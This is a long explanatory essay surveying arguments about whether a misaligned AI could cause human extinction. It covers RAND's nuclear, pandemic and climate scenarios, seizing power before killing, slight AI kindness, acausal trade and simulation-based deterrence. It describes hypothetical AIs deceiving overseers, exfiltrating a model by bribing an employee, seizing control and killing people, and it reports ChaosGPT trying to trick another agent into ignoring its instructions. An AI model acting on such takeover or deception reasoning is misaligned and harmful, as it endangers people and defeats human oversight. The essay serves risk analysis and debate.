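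Michael Vermeer, who led the work, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. The team did not count the collapse of society as extinction. It then tried to disprove the hypothesis by looking at nuclear war, pathogens and changes to the climate.

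Nine countries together have more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. Even if an AI launched them all, Vermeer expects some people would survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter, in which soot blocks sunlight and cools the planet. There are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland. The team found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons.

The team could not tell whether an AI-engineered pandemic was a likely extinction risk, but did not rule it out. Some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI's main obstacle would be reaching every one of them. It might also lose its electricity and computers as the workers who maintained them died.

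In the climate scenario, warming from carbon dioxide would not be enough to kill everyone, since people could move towards the poles. But other greenhouse gases are far more powerful, and some stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer writes that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the mass of plastic people make each year, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the study as calling this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". The study adds that it is unclear how AI would help cause it.

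In all three scenarios, the AI would need four things:

- an objective to cause human extinction
- control of key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to keep running without human maintainers
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and don't notice what it is doing

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need all four to succeed. He thinks it plausible that someone could create an AI that had them all, perhaps unintentionally. But he opposes halting AI development and prefers measures that would also reduce other dangers, such as cutting nuclear arsenals and watching for new diseases.

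A successful takeover like the one in *AI 2027* would largely meet the last three requirements. What the AI then did to people would depend mainly on whether it had an objective that led it to kill them.

### From mass death to extinction

An attack could kill almost everyone and still fall far short of extinction. The table starts from a population of 8.2 billion.

| Share of people who die | Survivors |
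|---|---|
| 90% | 820 million |
| 99% | 82 million |
| 99.99% | 820,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,200 |
| 99.99999% | 820 |

Vermeer points out that a pathogen killing 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species.

Where the survivors are matters as well as how many there are, because they would have to find one another. If the deaths were spread evenly, a town of 10,000 people would have one survivor and a city of a million would have 100. An island community of 800 that escaped completely would probably be better off than 800 people scattered across a continent. According to the RAND study, a small population would also be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, so humanity could still die out later even if enough people survived at first.

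*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why people would fail to stop the harm and why none of them would survive and adapt. Evidence that AI could cause a terrible disaster is not enough to answer those questions. ÓhÉigeartaigh's academic review, *Extinction of the human species*, concludes that extinction would take events that have been very improbable historically or have never happened.

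Unlike a volcano or a natural plague, a hostile AI would look for the people it missed. Suppose an attack leaves 820,000 people alive, and the AI searches repeatedly, each time killing nine tenths of those who remain. After six searches, the expected number of survivors is less than one. In practice, the people who escaped each search would be the best hidden, so later searches would probably find a smaller share of them. But the AI could keep building machines and better sensors, while the survivors would struggle to replace their equipment.

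In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin thinks a partial extermination is unlikely for a related reason. Armies, hospitals, power grids and factories limit the deaths from an attack while they work. Once they fail, people become far more vulnerable, so he expects a hostile superintelligence either to lose early or to kill everyone. He compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, while about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

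The comparison has a weakness, because passengers on a plane all go through the same impact, whereas people are spread across the planet. RAND's case for survivors depends on that spread. Levin's argument is more convincing for an AI that keeps growing after its first attack, because it could eventually reach everywhere people live.

### Taking power first

The Existential Risk Observatory, which works on threats to humanity's survival, objects in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) that the RAND study gives no reason why a superintelligent AI would limit itself to three kinds of attack that people have already thought of.

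The Observatory's main criticism is that RAND's hypothetical AI tries to kill everyone directly, when it could take power first. Conquerors rarely kill the whole population of a country they want to control. The Observatory cites the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people and was followed by the surrender of the Netherlands, a country of nine million. It calculates that taking control required killing only about 0.01% of the population. That figure excludes deaths in the earlier fighting, but including them would still keep it far below 1%. An AI might need even less force if it could manipulate people's beliefs or pay them to help.

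Once it was in control, an AI could cause human extinction by any means and at any speed. In the comments on the article, a reader objects that the Observatory should have described an actual strategy, and that RAND had deliberately limited its question to ways of killing everyone. The reply is that rulers have often committed genocide with simple technology, partly by making some of their subjects kill others. An AI that never lost control would also have billions of years to finish.

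If an AI with that much time only wanted humanity to end, it wouldn't have to kill anyone. It could prevent births and wait about a century. An AI that valued the killing itself would have less reason to wait. Critch and Tsimerman's taxonomy covers only killing, not falling birth rates.

The Observatory is right that seizing power could be much easier than killing everyone, and that seizing power would remove most of the obstacles RAND identifies. But it writes that extinction could follow "if desired", so its argument doesn't explain why an AI would want everyone dead.

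### Accident and intent

Vermeer writes that none of RAND's three scenarios could happen by accident. Soares, in *But why would the AI kill us?*, argues that a completely indifferent AI would kill everyone just by collecting resources. These claims seem to contradict each other because Vermeer and Soares assume the AI has very different amounts of power.

RAND considers an AI that starts in a world where people run the economy, monitor the AI and would fight back. This AI would have to intend human extinction to cause it, because killing everyone would take a long, difficult and secret project that couldn't be carried out by mistake. Soares considers an AI so powerful that people can't stop it and it doesn't have to hide anything.

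They also differ in the time they allow. Most deaths from a nuclear war or a pandemic would come within months or a few years, before an AI could transform the planet. Greenblatt's definition of extinction allows 300 years after the takeover, which is long enough for industry to grow until its heat or its demand for land made Earth unliveable.

RAND's climate scenario shows how much the AI's power matters. As long as governments can inspect and close factories, an AI would have to make the greenhouse gases in secret. If it ruled the world, its factories could release the same gases openly as waste, because cleaning them up would take effort and the heat would do its machines little harm. Everyone might then die even though no person or AI wanted that.

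Levin doubts that people would die so passively. If the oceans were about to boil, people would resist desperately, and the AI might exterminate them to remove the threat. That could happen if people could still threaten the AI, but their resistance would hardly affect its plans if it already had overwhelming power.

An AI can also aim to kill everyone without valuing their deaths. Consensus-1 does so in *AI 2027* because people are in the way of its industry. The story that Critch and Tsimerman class as killing intended by an AI is similar. In it, companies confine their most general AIs to special facilities and rely on human employees to carry out the AIs' decisions outside. Another AI, which makes social media posts, has acquired a desire to survive from being trained to imitate people. It sends a robot with a bag of cash to an employee of an AI company, who hands over a copy of a general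 AI out of both temptation and fear.

The two AIs announce that they have taken control of the internet and many of the world's robots. A large minority of people accept them as the new government, and a global war between their supporters and opponents kills much of humanity. The AIs keep the survivors comfortable and entertained while they secretly build an economy that needs no human workers. They then harvest people along with the rest of the living world.

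The AIs kill people deliberately, but their aims are to survive and to run profitable companies. They would have no reason to kill people if sparing them served those aims better. Critch and Tsimerman also use "intentional" broadly, counting deaths as intentional even if the killer means to kill only some people and almost everyone dies as a result.

### Where a wish to kill might come from

Writers who expect AI to cause human extinction rarely expect it to want extinction for its own sake. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that people would die as a side effect of an AI's pursuit of other goals, and *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, which criticizes them, describes their prediction the same way. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* dismisses "Will AI hate humanity?" as the wrong question, because an AI can be dangerous without being hostile.

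Hostility is also more specific than indifference, because a hostile AI's goal has to be about people in particular and count their deaths as good. Developers train models to help people, so a failure of training seems more likely to produce a distorted wish to please people than a wish to kill them.

A person could, however, tell an AI to kill everyone. In April 2023 someone did this with ChaosGPT, a modified version of Auto-GPT, which let a language model plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. According to Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to 'Destroy Humanity'* (2023), its goals included destroying humanity, establishing global dominance and attaining immortality. The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* adds that it ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and that the user gave it the character of a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI".

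ChaosGPT searched the web for the most destructive weapons and found an article about a Soviet nuclear bomb. It asked a second GPT-3.5 agent for help, which replied that it was focused on peace. ChaosGPT tried to trick the agent into ignoring its instructions, failed, and went back to searching the web. When Vice reported on it, its only effect on the world had been two posts to a Twitter account with 19 followers.

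The episode is now mainly of historical interest, since the model was far too weak to do what it was told. It is poor evidence that GPT-3.5 wanted to kill anyone, because the same model played the destroyer under one set of instructions and refused to help under another. But an AI that faithfully followed such an order could be as dangerous as one with a final goal of killing. The person who gave the order could normally cancel it, but not once the AI had killed them.

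The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* uses ChaosGPT to illustrate the "unilateralist's curse": when many people can each do something harmful alone, it takes only one of them to do it. Suppose a million people have access to an AI that could carry out an order to kill everyone, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of giving that order in any year. The chance that at least one does so that year is about 63%. If the AI reliably refused, the greatest danger would come from people who could retrain a capable model or remove its safeguards.

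Critch and Tsimerman suggest several reasons why someone might want everyone dead. Some people might wish to punish humanity for past atrocities or environmental damage. Others might want to end human suffering, give AIs a fresh start without people, or feel the power of killing everyone. In Critch and Tsimerman's story, small groups rehearse their plans with AI assistants in realistic simulations until they have corrected the flaws.

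Training could also produce hostility by accident, if an AI picked up goals about people that involved their deaths. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt calls this unlikely, partly because an AI that reflected on its goals would probably end up caring about something less specific than the condition of the people alive now. He guesses that, after a takeover, a wish to kill people or to change them beyond recognition adds about an 8% chance of many deaths and a 4% chance of extinction.

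Levin is less confident that a superintelligence would reflect so calmly. He argues that when present models defy people, they have usually slipped into a delusional or openly malicious persona. He imagines an AI whose physics experiment upsets its whole understanding of the world, after which it sets out to kill everyone, even if it loses a great deal by doing so. Axios reported in September 2026 that some AI agents had recently acted maliciously on their own, but that experts generally agree that today's chatbots are not plotting to end the world. A malicious persona in one conversation is very different from a goal that lasts through years of planning. An AI that became erratic enough to turn on people suddenly might act too early and reveal its intentions.

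Greenblatt's last possibility is that one powerful agent might threaten people to influence another. He thinks this would probably lead to outcomes worse than death. Suppose one AI would give up as much as 10 units of resources to save humanity, and a second AI is indifferent to people. The second AI could demand 5 units and threaten to kill everyone if the first refused. The first AI might not believe the threat, because the second would gain nothing by carrying it out. To make the threat credible, the second AI could build a machine that would kill people unless the first handed over the resources. That machine would be hostile even though its maker was not. People would be in danger because the first AI cared about them. The first AI could protect them by convincing others that it never gives in to threats, since nobody would then gain anything by making one.

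## An AI with a very small reason to keep people alive

A completely indifferent AI would kill everyone to gain even a trillionth more resources. But if the gain from killing people is that small, an AI with a very small reason to keep them alive might spare them. Christiano made this argument in 2023 in his replies to Soares, and Greenblatt built on it two years later in his notes for Redwood Research. Both think that once an AI has won, even a faint preference for people's survival would probably be enough to stop industrial expansion from killing them. Such a preference would do much less to prevent killing during the takeover.

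### What it would cost to spare people

For the AI, the main drawback of keeping people alive is probably delay, because it would have to slow its industry to keep Earth liveable. Christiano guesses the delay would be around a month, not a year. Greenblatt thinks it would probably be under a month and very likely under a year.

In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) estimates that the reachable universe shrinks by about one part in five billion a year as distant galaxies recede, so a month's delay would lose one part in 60 billion. That is far less than a billionth, the upper limit Greenblatt gives for how much of everything the AI could eventually reach would be used up by preserving Earth.

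The AI would lose far less by leaving Earth its sunlight than it would from the delay. Earth receives just under half a billionth of the Sun's light, and a commenter on Yudkowsky's *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, the LessWrong version of his sunlight essay, points out that the AI would also have the rest of the reachable universe. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (Nesov, 2025) puts the number of reachable galaxies at about 4 billion. If each has 100 billion stars, Earth's sunlight is about 10⁻³⁰ of the total. Christiano likewise considers a ruined climate a much more important danger than a swarm of solar collectors.

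An AI could also keep people alive more cheaply than by preserving Earth.

| What the AI preserves | Share of resources it gives up | What happens to people now alive |
|---|---|---|
| Earth as a liveable planet | Under a billionth | They can stay where they are |
| Human bodies in shelters | Less than for preserving Earth | They live on after Earth becomes unliveable |
| Uploads only | About a trillionth, perhaps less | Their bodies die and their minds run as software |
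| Genetic data and archives | Almost nothing | They all die, but the AI can create new people later |

The first three rows follow Greenblatt. The last row comes from a discussion below Nesov's post. He suggests there that a very stingy AI could, when convenient, recreate humanity from genetic data and internet archives, starting with a society of AIs posing as humans.

An AI has a reason to choose whichever option satisfies its goal and uses the fewest resources. If it wanted people to go on living outdoors, it would have to preserve Earth, but if it wanted only human minds to continue, it could scan everyone and then use the planet for something else. Christiano thinks the difference between bodies and scans matters for an AI that would devote only a trillionth of its resources to people, but that at a billionth nobody would have to die.

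### The break-even point

Let the value that an AI places on using everything it could reach be 1, and let *w* be the value it places on people's survival. If sparing people costs it a share *f* of its resources, it ends up with 1 − *f* + *w* by sparing them and 1 by killing them. It will spare them if

*w* > *f*

With Greenblatt's upper figure for preserving Earth, *f* is one billionth. If *w* is one millionth, the AI gains a thousand times as much from people's survival as it gives up. If *w* is only one hundred-billionth, the AI won't give up that much to preserve Earth, but it will still keep uploads of people if those are enough to satisfy it.

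Christiano points out that humanity would easily spend more than a trillionth of the world economy, about $100 a year, on many odd causes, such as treating fictional characters well or respecting gods that hardly anyone believes in.

However, *w* compares people with everything else the AI could have, which is an enormous amount. A reader of Greenblatt's notes imagines an AI that loses one point for every person who dies and gains 1,000 points for every star it uses. Eight billion deaths would be as bad for this AI as losing eight million stars, so it would give up the whole solar system to save humanity. But on the figures above, each year of delay puts about 80 billion stars out of reach, so the AI would kill everyone to avoid an hour's delay. If it valued people's survival as much as one galaxy, it would wait up to 15 months.

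The LessWrong post *I think there's a fallacy in going from "slight caring"…* argues that an AI might sincerely prefer that Earth survive but care more about the galaxies it would lose by sparing it. Someone replying in the same discussion accepts this, and explains that "slight caring" is supposed to mean that the AI would accept small losses in the decisions it faces. They also accept that an AI concerned only with the final arrangement of matter might not care about keeping people alive at all. So the argument that slight caring would save people works only if the AI cares enough to accept the actual loss, which depends heavily on how long it has to wait.

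### Impatience and neglect

The calculation so far assumes that the AI doesn't mind waiting, except for the galaxies it loses. An impatient AI also values results less the later they come. With a discount rate of 1% a year, it values something a year away 1% less than the same thing now. If everything it wants arrives a month late, it loses

1 − 1.01^(−1/12) ≈ 0.0008

or about 8 parts in 10,000. That is over 800,000 times the billionth in the earlier example, so even an AI that gave people's survival a weight of one millionth would no longer wait.

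| Discount rate per year | Cost of a month's delay |
|---|---|
| None | 1 part in 60 billion, from lost galaxies |
| 0.0000012% | 1 part in a billion |
| 0.01% | 8 parts in a million |
| 1% | 8 parts in 10,000 |
| 10% | 8 parts in 1,000 |

An impatient AI also has less use for the distant universe. If it discounts the future at 1% a year, anything a thousand years away is worth about a 20,000th of what it would be worth now, so the AI would mostly want what it could get from the solar system and nearby stars. Earth makes up about half the mass of the four rocky planets, so leaving it alone could be a real sacrifice for an AI that needed rock and metal soon.

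Greenblatt observes that one advantage of an AI's impatience for people is that it makes takeover less attractive to the AI. If much of the value would be gone by the time the AI won, it might prefer a deal that benefited it immediately.

Greenblatt also considers an AI that cares slightly about people but never gets round to saving them. Human organisations are bad at very small tasks unrelated to their main work, because somebody has to notice the task, plan it and make room for it. An AI in charge of a vast industrial expansion might do better, since it would already be planning in great detail. Greenblatt thinks such neglect is possible but unlikely. Competition with rival AIs could also override a slight concern for people.

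### Whether a low price helps

Yudkowsky's main reply is a comparison with Bernard Arnault, who doesn't give $77 to everyone who would like it. In an essay for MIRI, Yudkowsky adds that giving at random wouldn't help much either. If Arnault spent $77 at a time on arbitrary things, he would run out of money before he had bought three billion of them. There are far more possible things to buy than that, so any particular request would probably go unmet.

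Commenters on LessWrong replied that Arnault does give money away. One put his donations at about $100 million, which is less than a thousandth of his fortune but far more than a billionth. Another thought a pension was a better comparison. Suppose you founded a company that earned you $77 a year, and Arnault seized it and built it into a business worth billions. If you asked him to keep paying you that $77 so you didn't starve, he would probably agree. People would likewise be asking an AI to leave them something they already had, which is a more sympathetic request than asking for a random gift.

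A defender of Yudkowsky answered that this argument gives humanity a special status that an AI might not recognise. The defender added that by the time an AI was powerful enough to decide, it might have a long line of predecessors, most of them machines, and people would be one of many things it could choose to preserve. The reply was that people already exist, so the AI can't avoid deciding what happens to them, but it might well never think of most other causes.

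None of this refutes Yudkowsky's narrow point that an AI would need a reason to keep people alive, even if doing so took very few of its resources. Christiano accepts that point, but thinks the AI may well have such a reason.

### Whether an AI would care about people

Christiano defines kindness here as willingness to spend some resources helping existing weak agents get what they want. Humans are the only example so far of highly intelligent minds, and he estimates that they would collectively spend far more than a millionth of their resources this way. He finds it strange to be confident that an AI would be at least a million times less kind than humans.

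He also argues that messy preferences make some kindness more likely. Suppose an AI's preferences have a thousand parts, and each part independently has a 0.1% chance of including some concern for people. The chance that at least one part does is about 63%. Even if that part carried only a thousandth of the total weight, that would be a million times the weight needed for the AI to preserve Earth, if doing so took one billionth of its resources. The 63% figure depends on the parts being independent. If the same features of training shaped every part, a thousand parts might be no more likely to include kindness than one.

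Training could encourage kindness because developers train AIs to imitate people, many of whom are kind, and because AIs get better results in training by treating people well. Christiano thinks these pressures look at least as strong as the ones that made humans kind. He accepts that an AI might still end up with no kindness, but thinks the evidence could support about even or somewhat lower odds that it has some, rather than odds near zero.

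By Christiano's account, Yudkowsky traces human kindness to about ten accidents of human development. For example, people needed to trade favours, and they understood others by imagining being in their place. Yudkowsky concludes that kindness would be fairly rare among aliens and almost impossible in current kinds of AI. Christiano concludes nearly the opposite, because if ten separate things each made humans somewhat kinder, other minds would probably have some features of their own that produce kindness. It would take a remarkable coincidence for all such features to be missing.

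The objection Christiano finds most persuasive is that developers keep training an AI as it becomes more intelligent, so training could remove any kindness that hindered it. Evolution, by contrast, shaped human motives while people were too unintelligent to calculate when kindness would benefit them, and it has had little time since to remove the excess. Christiano replies that training would remove kindness only if kindness made the AI perform worse in training. He agrees that an AI would stop being kind if developers trained it for long enough on tasks where kindness was a serious handicap.

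Soares doubts that humans are kind in the way the argument requires. He thinks that people who met a young alien civilisation would try to teach it the meaning of friendship rather than simply grant its wishes, because their wish to help is mixed up with their other values. He adds that an agent may pass up something that takes few resources because it sees something similar that it likes more. An AI that cared slightly about people might spend the same resources on beings that it preferred to people.

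### Slight care that goes wrong

In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* (2025), part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares develop this objection. They argue that an AI with a few human-like preferences is very different from one that has every human value but gives them all a low weight. For example, a superintelligence that shared every human value except the love of novelty might make people live the same perfect day over and over.

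An AI's preferences would probably interfere with one another. People who want to conserve nature might still remove the parasites that eat animals alive, if they had the technology. Likewise, an AI that wanted to preserve humanity would probably want to make some changes to it first.

Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that even a simple wish, such as "free people getting what they want", can mean many things. An AI might grant every request, including one to destroy humanity. It might govern people forever by the values of the 2020s, or steer their development towards its own odd tastes. It might count nearly all living things as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Or it might put everyone's mind into a simulation and leave them alone, letting the first person to master the system become a permanent dictator. Yudkowsky and Soares don't predict any of these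 outcomes. Their best guess is that an AI wouldn't pick up such a preference at all, or would lose it when it reflected on its goals and modified itself.

Christiano replies that ordinary kindness includes paying attention to how the other side reacts. If a powerful species wanted to help a weaker one that could speak clearly, and the weaker one said the proposed help would be as bad as death, a kind helper would try something else. It wouldn't need a complete theory of what the weaker species would want after ideal reflection. Another participant adds that the wish not to die is so simple and deep that almost any attempt to work out what people want should reveal it.

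This reply makes a stronger case that people would survive than that they would live well. Several of the futures Yudkowsky and Soares describe leave people alive, including the one with the values of the 2020s. Soares said the exchange had moved him somewhat towards expecting an AI to keep people alive but alter them, rather than kill them. He also agrees that an AI would have a decent chance of giving people an enjoyable future if it were willing to use a trillionth of its resources on their wishes in exactly the right way.

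The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how training forms an AI's motives, and much less about astronomy or economics. They need to know whether training on human text and human approval makes an AI care about people or only makes it good at appearing to care, whether that concern would be for the people who actually exist, and whether it would survive once the AI started to redesign itself. Human kindness is some evidence on these questions, but it comes from a single species and from a process very different from AI training.

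### Payment from aliens

An AI with no concern for people might still preserve them if someone else, such as an alien civilisation, paid it to. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would kill everyone and store scans of their brains in case aliens wanted to buy them. Friendly aliens might then run the scans and give those people a small place to live.

Soares doesn't think this is much reason for hope. The AI would act purely for profit, and people would depend entirely on the kindness of the aliens. The AI would also have no need to keep anyone's body alive unless buyers insisted.

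Aliens might also influence the AI without offering a payment. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay suggests that other civilisations would judge whether to trust an AI by how it had treated its creators. The AI could ignore this only if it was sure it would never meet anyone of similar strength, and becoming sure might take millions of years. Protecting its reputation could be worth more to it than the materials in one planet. But aliens might admire an AI for its efficiency, or not care how it had treated a weaker species.

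### Trade with people the AI will never meet

Some writers think an AI could also trade with agents too far away to communicate with. Suppose a distant civilisation wants humanity to survive, and the AI wants paperclips. The civilisation can work out what kinds of AI are likely to exist and how they would behave. It makes paperclips only for the ones it predicts will spare people. An AI that can work out this policy has a reason to spare people, even though it will never see the paperclips. This is called acausal trade, because neither side's action causes the other's.

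The distant civilisation might even be human. On one interpretation of quantum mechanics, the universe constantly splits into branches, and people may have built a safe superintelligence in some of them. They could then trade for the survival of people in branches where AI took over. Greenblatt notes that only a tiny fraction of such civilisations would have to take part, but that the AI would also need to care about this kind of trade, and it isn't obvious that it would.

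Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, turns the idea into a plan based on simulations. If humanity builds a safe superintelligence, humanity uses a small part of its resources to simulate worlds like the present one, in enough detail to fool a newly powerful AI. If an AI takes over one of these worlds and permanently commits itself to leaving people alone before it becomes clever enough to detect the simulation, the simulators reward it with ten real planets. If it harms people or starts testing whether its world is real, it gets at most a computer to run on.

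An AI that takes over the real world then can't be sure that it isn't in one of the simulations. Let *q* be the probability that it is. By sparing people, it gains ten planets if the world is simulated and gives up one planet, Earth, if the world is real. An AI that values every planet equally should spare people if

10*q* > 1 − *q*

which means that *q* has to be more than 1/11, or about 9%. If a year's delay matters more to the AI than Earth does, the simulators have to pay more. Matolcsi puts the cost of a year at no more than a hundred-millionth of the reachable resources, even if aliens are expanding towards Earth and claiming space in the meantime. He thinks enough people would agree to spend about a ten-millionth, which is again ten times the cost.

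The plan only requires the AI to predict what its simulators would reward, much as it learned to predict what people would reward in training. It doesn't have to care about people or understand what would be best for them. Matolcsi says he would give the AI the full ten planets if it left people in peace, but only two if it kept a small population or good-quality uploads. He would also reduce the reward for each death during the takeover, although he admits that this would hardly deter an AI that needed to kill people to take over.

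Soares had already argued against weaker versions of the idea. He thinks an AI could tell reality from anything people can simulate today, because reality contains far more computing power. This argument is weaker against Matolcsi's version, in which the simulators control a large part of the universe and test the AI while it is still young. Soares also thinks a well-designed AI would ignore threats. Matolcsi agrees that nobody should make threats, and intends every simulated AI to be better off for having existed.

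Soares's strongest objection is that successful branches might be extremely rare. If saving humanity from its present position took the equivalent of 75 coin tosses all landing the right way, there would be about 4 × 10²² doomed branches for every one that survived. With roughly 4 × 10²⁰ stars within reach, the survivors couldn't give even one star to each doomed branch. A person who gives humanity a 20% chance can't rule this out, because the 20% may only reflect uncertainty about whether nearly all branches succeed or nearly all fail.

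Matolcsi replies that the civilisations rewarding the AI for sparing people don't have to come from branches that separated recently. A human civilisation that took a different path 200 years ago could run similar simulations, and small accidents over that time might have changed a great deal. Soares answers that more distantly related civilisations would also have many more doomed civilisations to rescue. They might care less about the people alive in this one, or prefer to spend their resources on improving their own world.

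Other commenters raise practical problems. One is that an AI that had taken over could run its own simulations, in which young AIs were free to pursue their goals. This would make it less likely that any given AI was in a simulation run by humans. Matolcsi thinks humans would put more resources into simulations than the AI would, because some of them would give up several planets to save one Earth. Wei Dai objects that nobody alive today can bind their descendants to carry out the plan. Matolcsi compares his promise to a child's vow to spend a hundred-millionth of his future fortune on action figures, which he thinks a rich adult would probably keep. Wei Dai doubts that future people would feel they owed anything to their former selves.

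A purely selfish AI could respond to a payment like this, but only if someone was willing to pay and the AI believed an offer it couldn't check. A reader of Greenblatt's notes still finds trade with aliens (5–10%) a more likely motive than slight kindness (1%). Christiano finds both kinds of motive credible.

### Comfortable but permanent disempowerment

If an AI has enough reason to keep people alive, they might live very well. Nesov thinks the most likely result of the current course of AI development is that humanity survives in comfort but permanently loses nearly all of the universe to AIs. He argues that people treat animals badly mainly when they can profit from it, as in factory farming, and that species die out when protecting them takes a lot of resources. A mature superintelligence would have no use for human labour, so it would gain nothing by making people's lives unpleasant.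 Once people could no longer threaten it, protecting them would also take very few resources.

Nesov expects the AI to provide excellent medicine, housing and government within whatever share of resources it allowed people. This would take little effort, because the AI would already have the technology. But people would be permanently limited in matter and energy. Those who wanted to extend their minds to match the leading AIs could never get enough computing power, and in the very distant future humanity's small share would run out sooner than a larger one.

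All of this depends on AIs caring at least slightly about humanity. Nesov thinks training on human writing, or partly successful attempts to give AIs good values, could be enough to produce this concern. He compares it to the reluctance most people would feel about letting a civilisation of intelligent octopuses die out if saving it was safe and almost free. He also assumes that AIs can keep their values stable as they build their successors.

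Critics in the discussion of his post call this a fragile balance, because people would die if the AI cared a little less and might get a real share of power if it cared a little more. One critic points to humanity's treatment of indigenous peoples and endangered species as a bad example for AIs that learn from human data. Another commenter replies that people do put some effort into preserving endangered species and historic objects, and that a similar share of an AI's resources would be enough to preserve humanity.

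Nesov's forecast is about "the future of humanity", which he defines as everything that grows out of present human civilisation, and which could consist mostly of minds that were never biological humans. An AI that killed everyone and later recreated humanity from genetic data would preserve the future of humanity in this sense, so his forecast is less reassuring for people alive today than it first appears. The forecast also excludes the transition, while AIs are still too weak to ignore human resistance. He thinks there could be mass deaths or even extinction during that period.

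Nesov doesn't think comfortable disempowerment is a good reason to build superintelligence soon. At Ord's rate, waiting a thousand years would put only one part in five million of the universe out of humanity's reach, while handing the universe to AIs would lose humanity nearly all of it.

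## An AI whose main goal needs people or is about them

An AI could have a much stronger reason to keep people alive than slight care for them. It might need them to achieve its main goal, as an egg farmer needs hens, or the goal might be about them, such as making people happy. People would then be more likely to survive than under an indifferent AI. But the AI would treat them in whatever way best served its goal, so they would live well only if the goal required it.

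### Keeping people because they are interesting

Elon Musk proposed a goal of the first kind in July 2023, when he launched the AI company xAI. He argued that the safest AI would probably be as curious and truthful as possible, because to a superintelligence "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity", as Fortune (2023) reported. He preferred this to programming an AI with morality, because someone would have to choose whose morality to use, and he feared that an AI taught what is good might flip to the opposite.

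Musk explained the idea more fully in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said an AI that wanted to understand the universe would want to see how humanity develops, and that Mars is boring by comparison because it is mostly rocks. If the AI killed everyone, he argued, it would gain only enough material for a tiny number of extra robots, all alike, and would never see what people might become.

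Musk doesn't expect people to control an AI that is vastly smarter than they are. When Patel pointed out that humans are not helping chimpanzees to spread, Musk answered that humans could exterminate chimpanzees but have given them protected areas instead. He hopes for something better than a reserve, and mentions Iain Banks's Culture novels, in which people live in abundance alongside far more intelligent machines. He says an AI might not stick to its mission and his plan only improves the odds.

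Patel objected that people may be more interesting than rocks but less interesting than whatever the AI could turn them into. Musk's reply about identical robots doesn't fully answer this, because the AI could make new kinds of things instead of copies. Suppose it scores one point for each different kind of mind it can study, and preserving Earth would take a billionth of its resources. If all its resources could support a billion kinds of mind, that billionth would support one, and the AI would score the same whether or not it spared people. If they could support a trillion kinds, clearing Earth would make room for a thousand new ones, and the AI would keep people only if it found them as interesting as a thousand of the alternatives.

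A curious AI might also treat people badly. In Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), Scott Alexander points out that scientists are curious about fruit flies but usually harm the flies they study. An AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. It might dissect a few thousand people and study the rest in simulations. Once it had learned what it wanted to know about human happiness, it could move on, as scientists have done after building colonies of contented rats.

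Developers might not get the kind of curiosity they wanted, either. Alexander imagines an AI that earns rewards in training by exploring jungles and icy moons. It might really want to know the position of every atom in the solar system, which would be easiest if the solar system were empty. Musk expects contact with reality to keep an AI truthful, since a rocket built on false beliefs blows up. Patel answered that Soviet and Nazi physicists also had to be right about physics, but that this didn't make it safe to give their governments more power.

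In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares reject some people's view that any intelligent AI will become curious, whatever its developers intend. An AI can estimate how useful information is likely to be and investigate when it is worth the effort, without enjoying discovery for its own sake. Such an AI would study people only for as long as the results helped with its other goals.

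### Symmetry and egg-laying hens

Yudkowsky and Soares answer Musk's proposal directly in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution* (2025), from the same supplement. They replace truth with symmetry in their example, because "truth" sounds so pleasant that it can hide the problem. An AI that loved symmetrical things wouldn't need to keep people, even though their left and right sides roughly match and they make a great many car wheels. It could rearrange the atoms in their bodies into something more symmetrical, and build factories that made wheels without them.

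Suppose the AI values symmetry, but has an unusual idea of it that ranks human bodies above everything else. It would still have no reason to keep today's people alive, since it could clone the most symmetrical person or engineer more symmetrical ones. It would also have no reason to let people move freely, because storing them in a small space would leave room for more.

Hens show how this can work. They are in no danger of dying out, because people have no more efficient way to make eggs. But factory farms mainly want to produce as many eggs as possible as cheaply as possible, so they keep hens in miserable conditions. Farmers have also bred hens that lay faster than those of a thousand years ago, and some meat chickens that grow breasts so large they can't walk.

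Hens live better when someone with power cares about them as well as their eggs. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that an AI would likewise have to care about people at least a little to keep them alive and well.

The comparison fits best when the goal is to produce as much of something as possible. Musk's AI would want to watch a civilisation develop, and it couldn't learn much about that from people in cages, just as a biologist can't learn everything about wild chimpanzees from those in a zoo. It would therefore have some reason to leave at least one group of people free. But it would have no reason to protect them from war or disease, and it might start wars to study their effects.

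### Getting what the goal describes

A goal about people avoids some of these problems because the AI can't replace them with machines. But the AI might achieve the goal in a way nobody wanted, which Bostrom calls perverse instantiation in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The philosopher John Danaher explains the idea in a summary for IEET, a technology-ethics institute.

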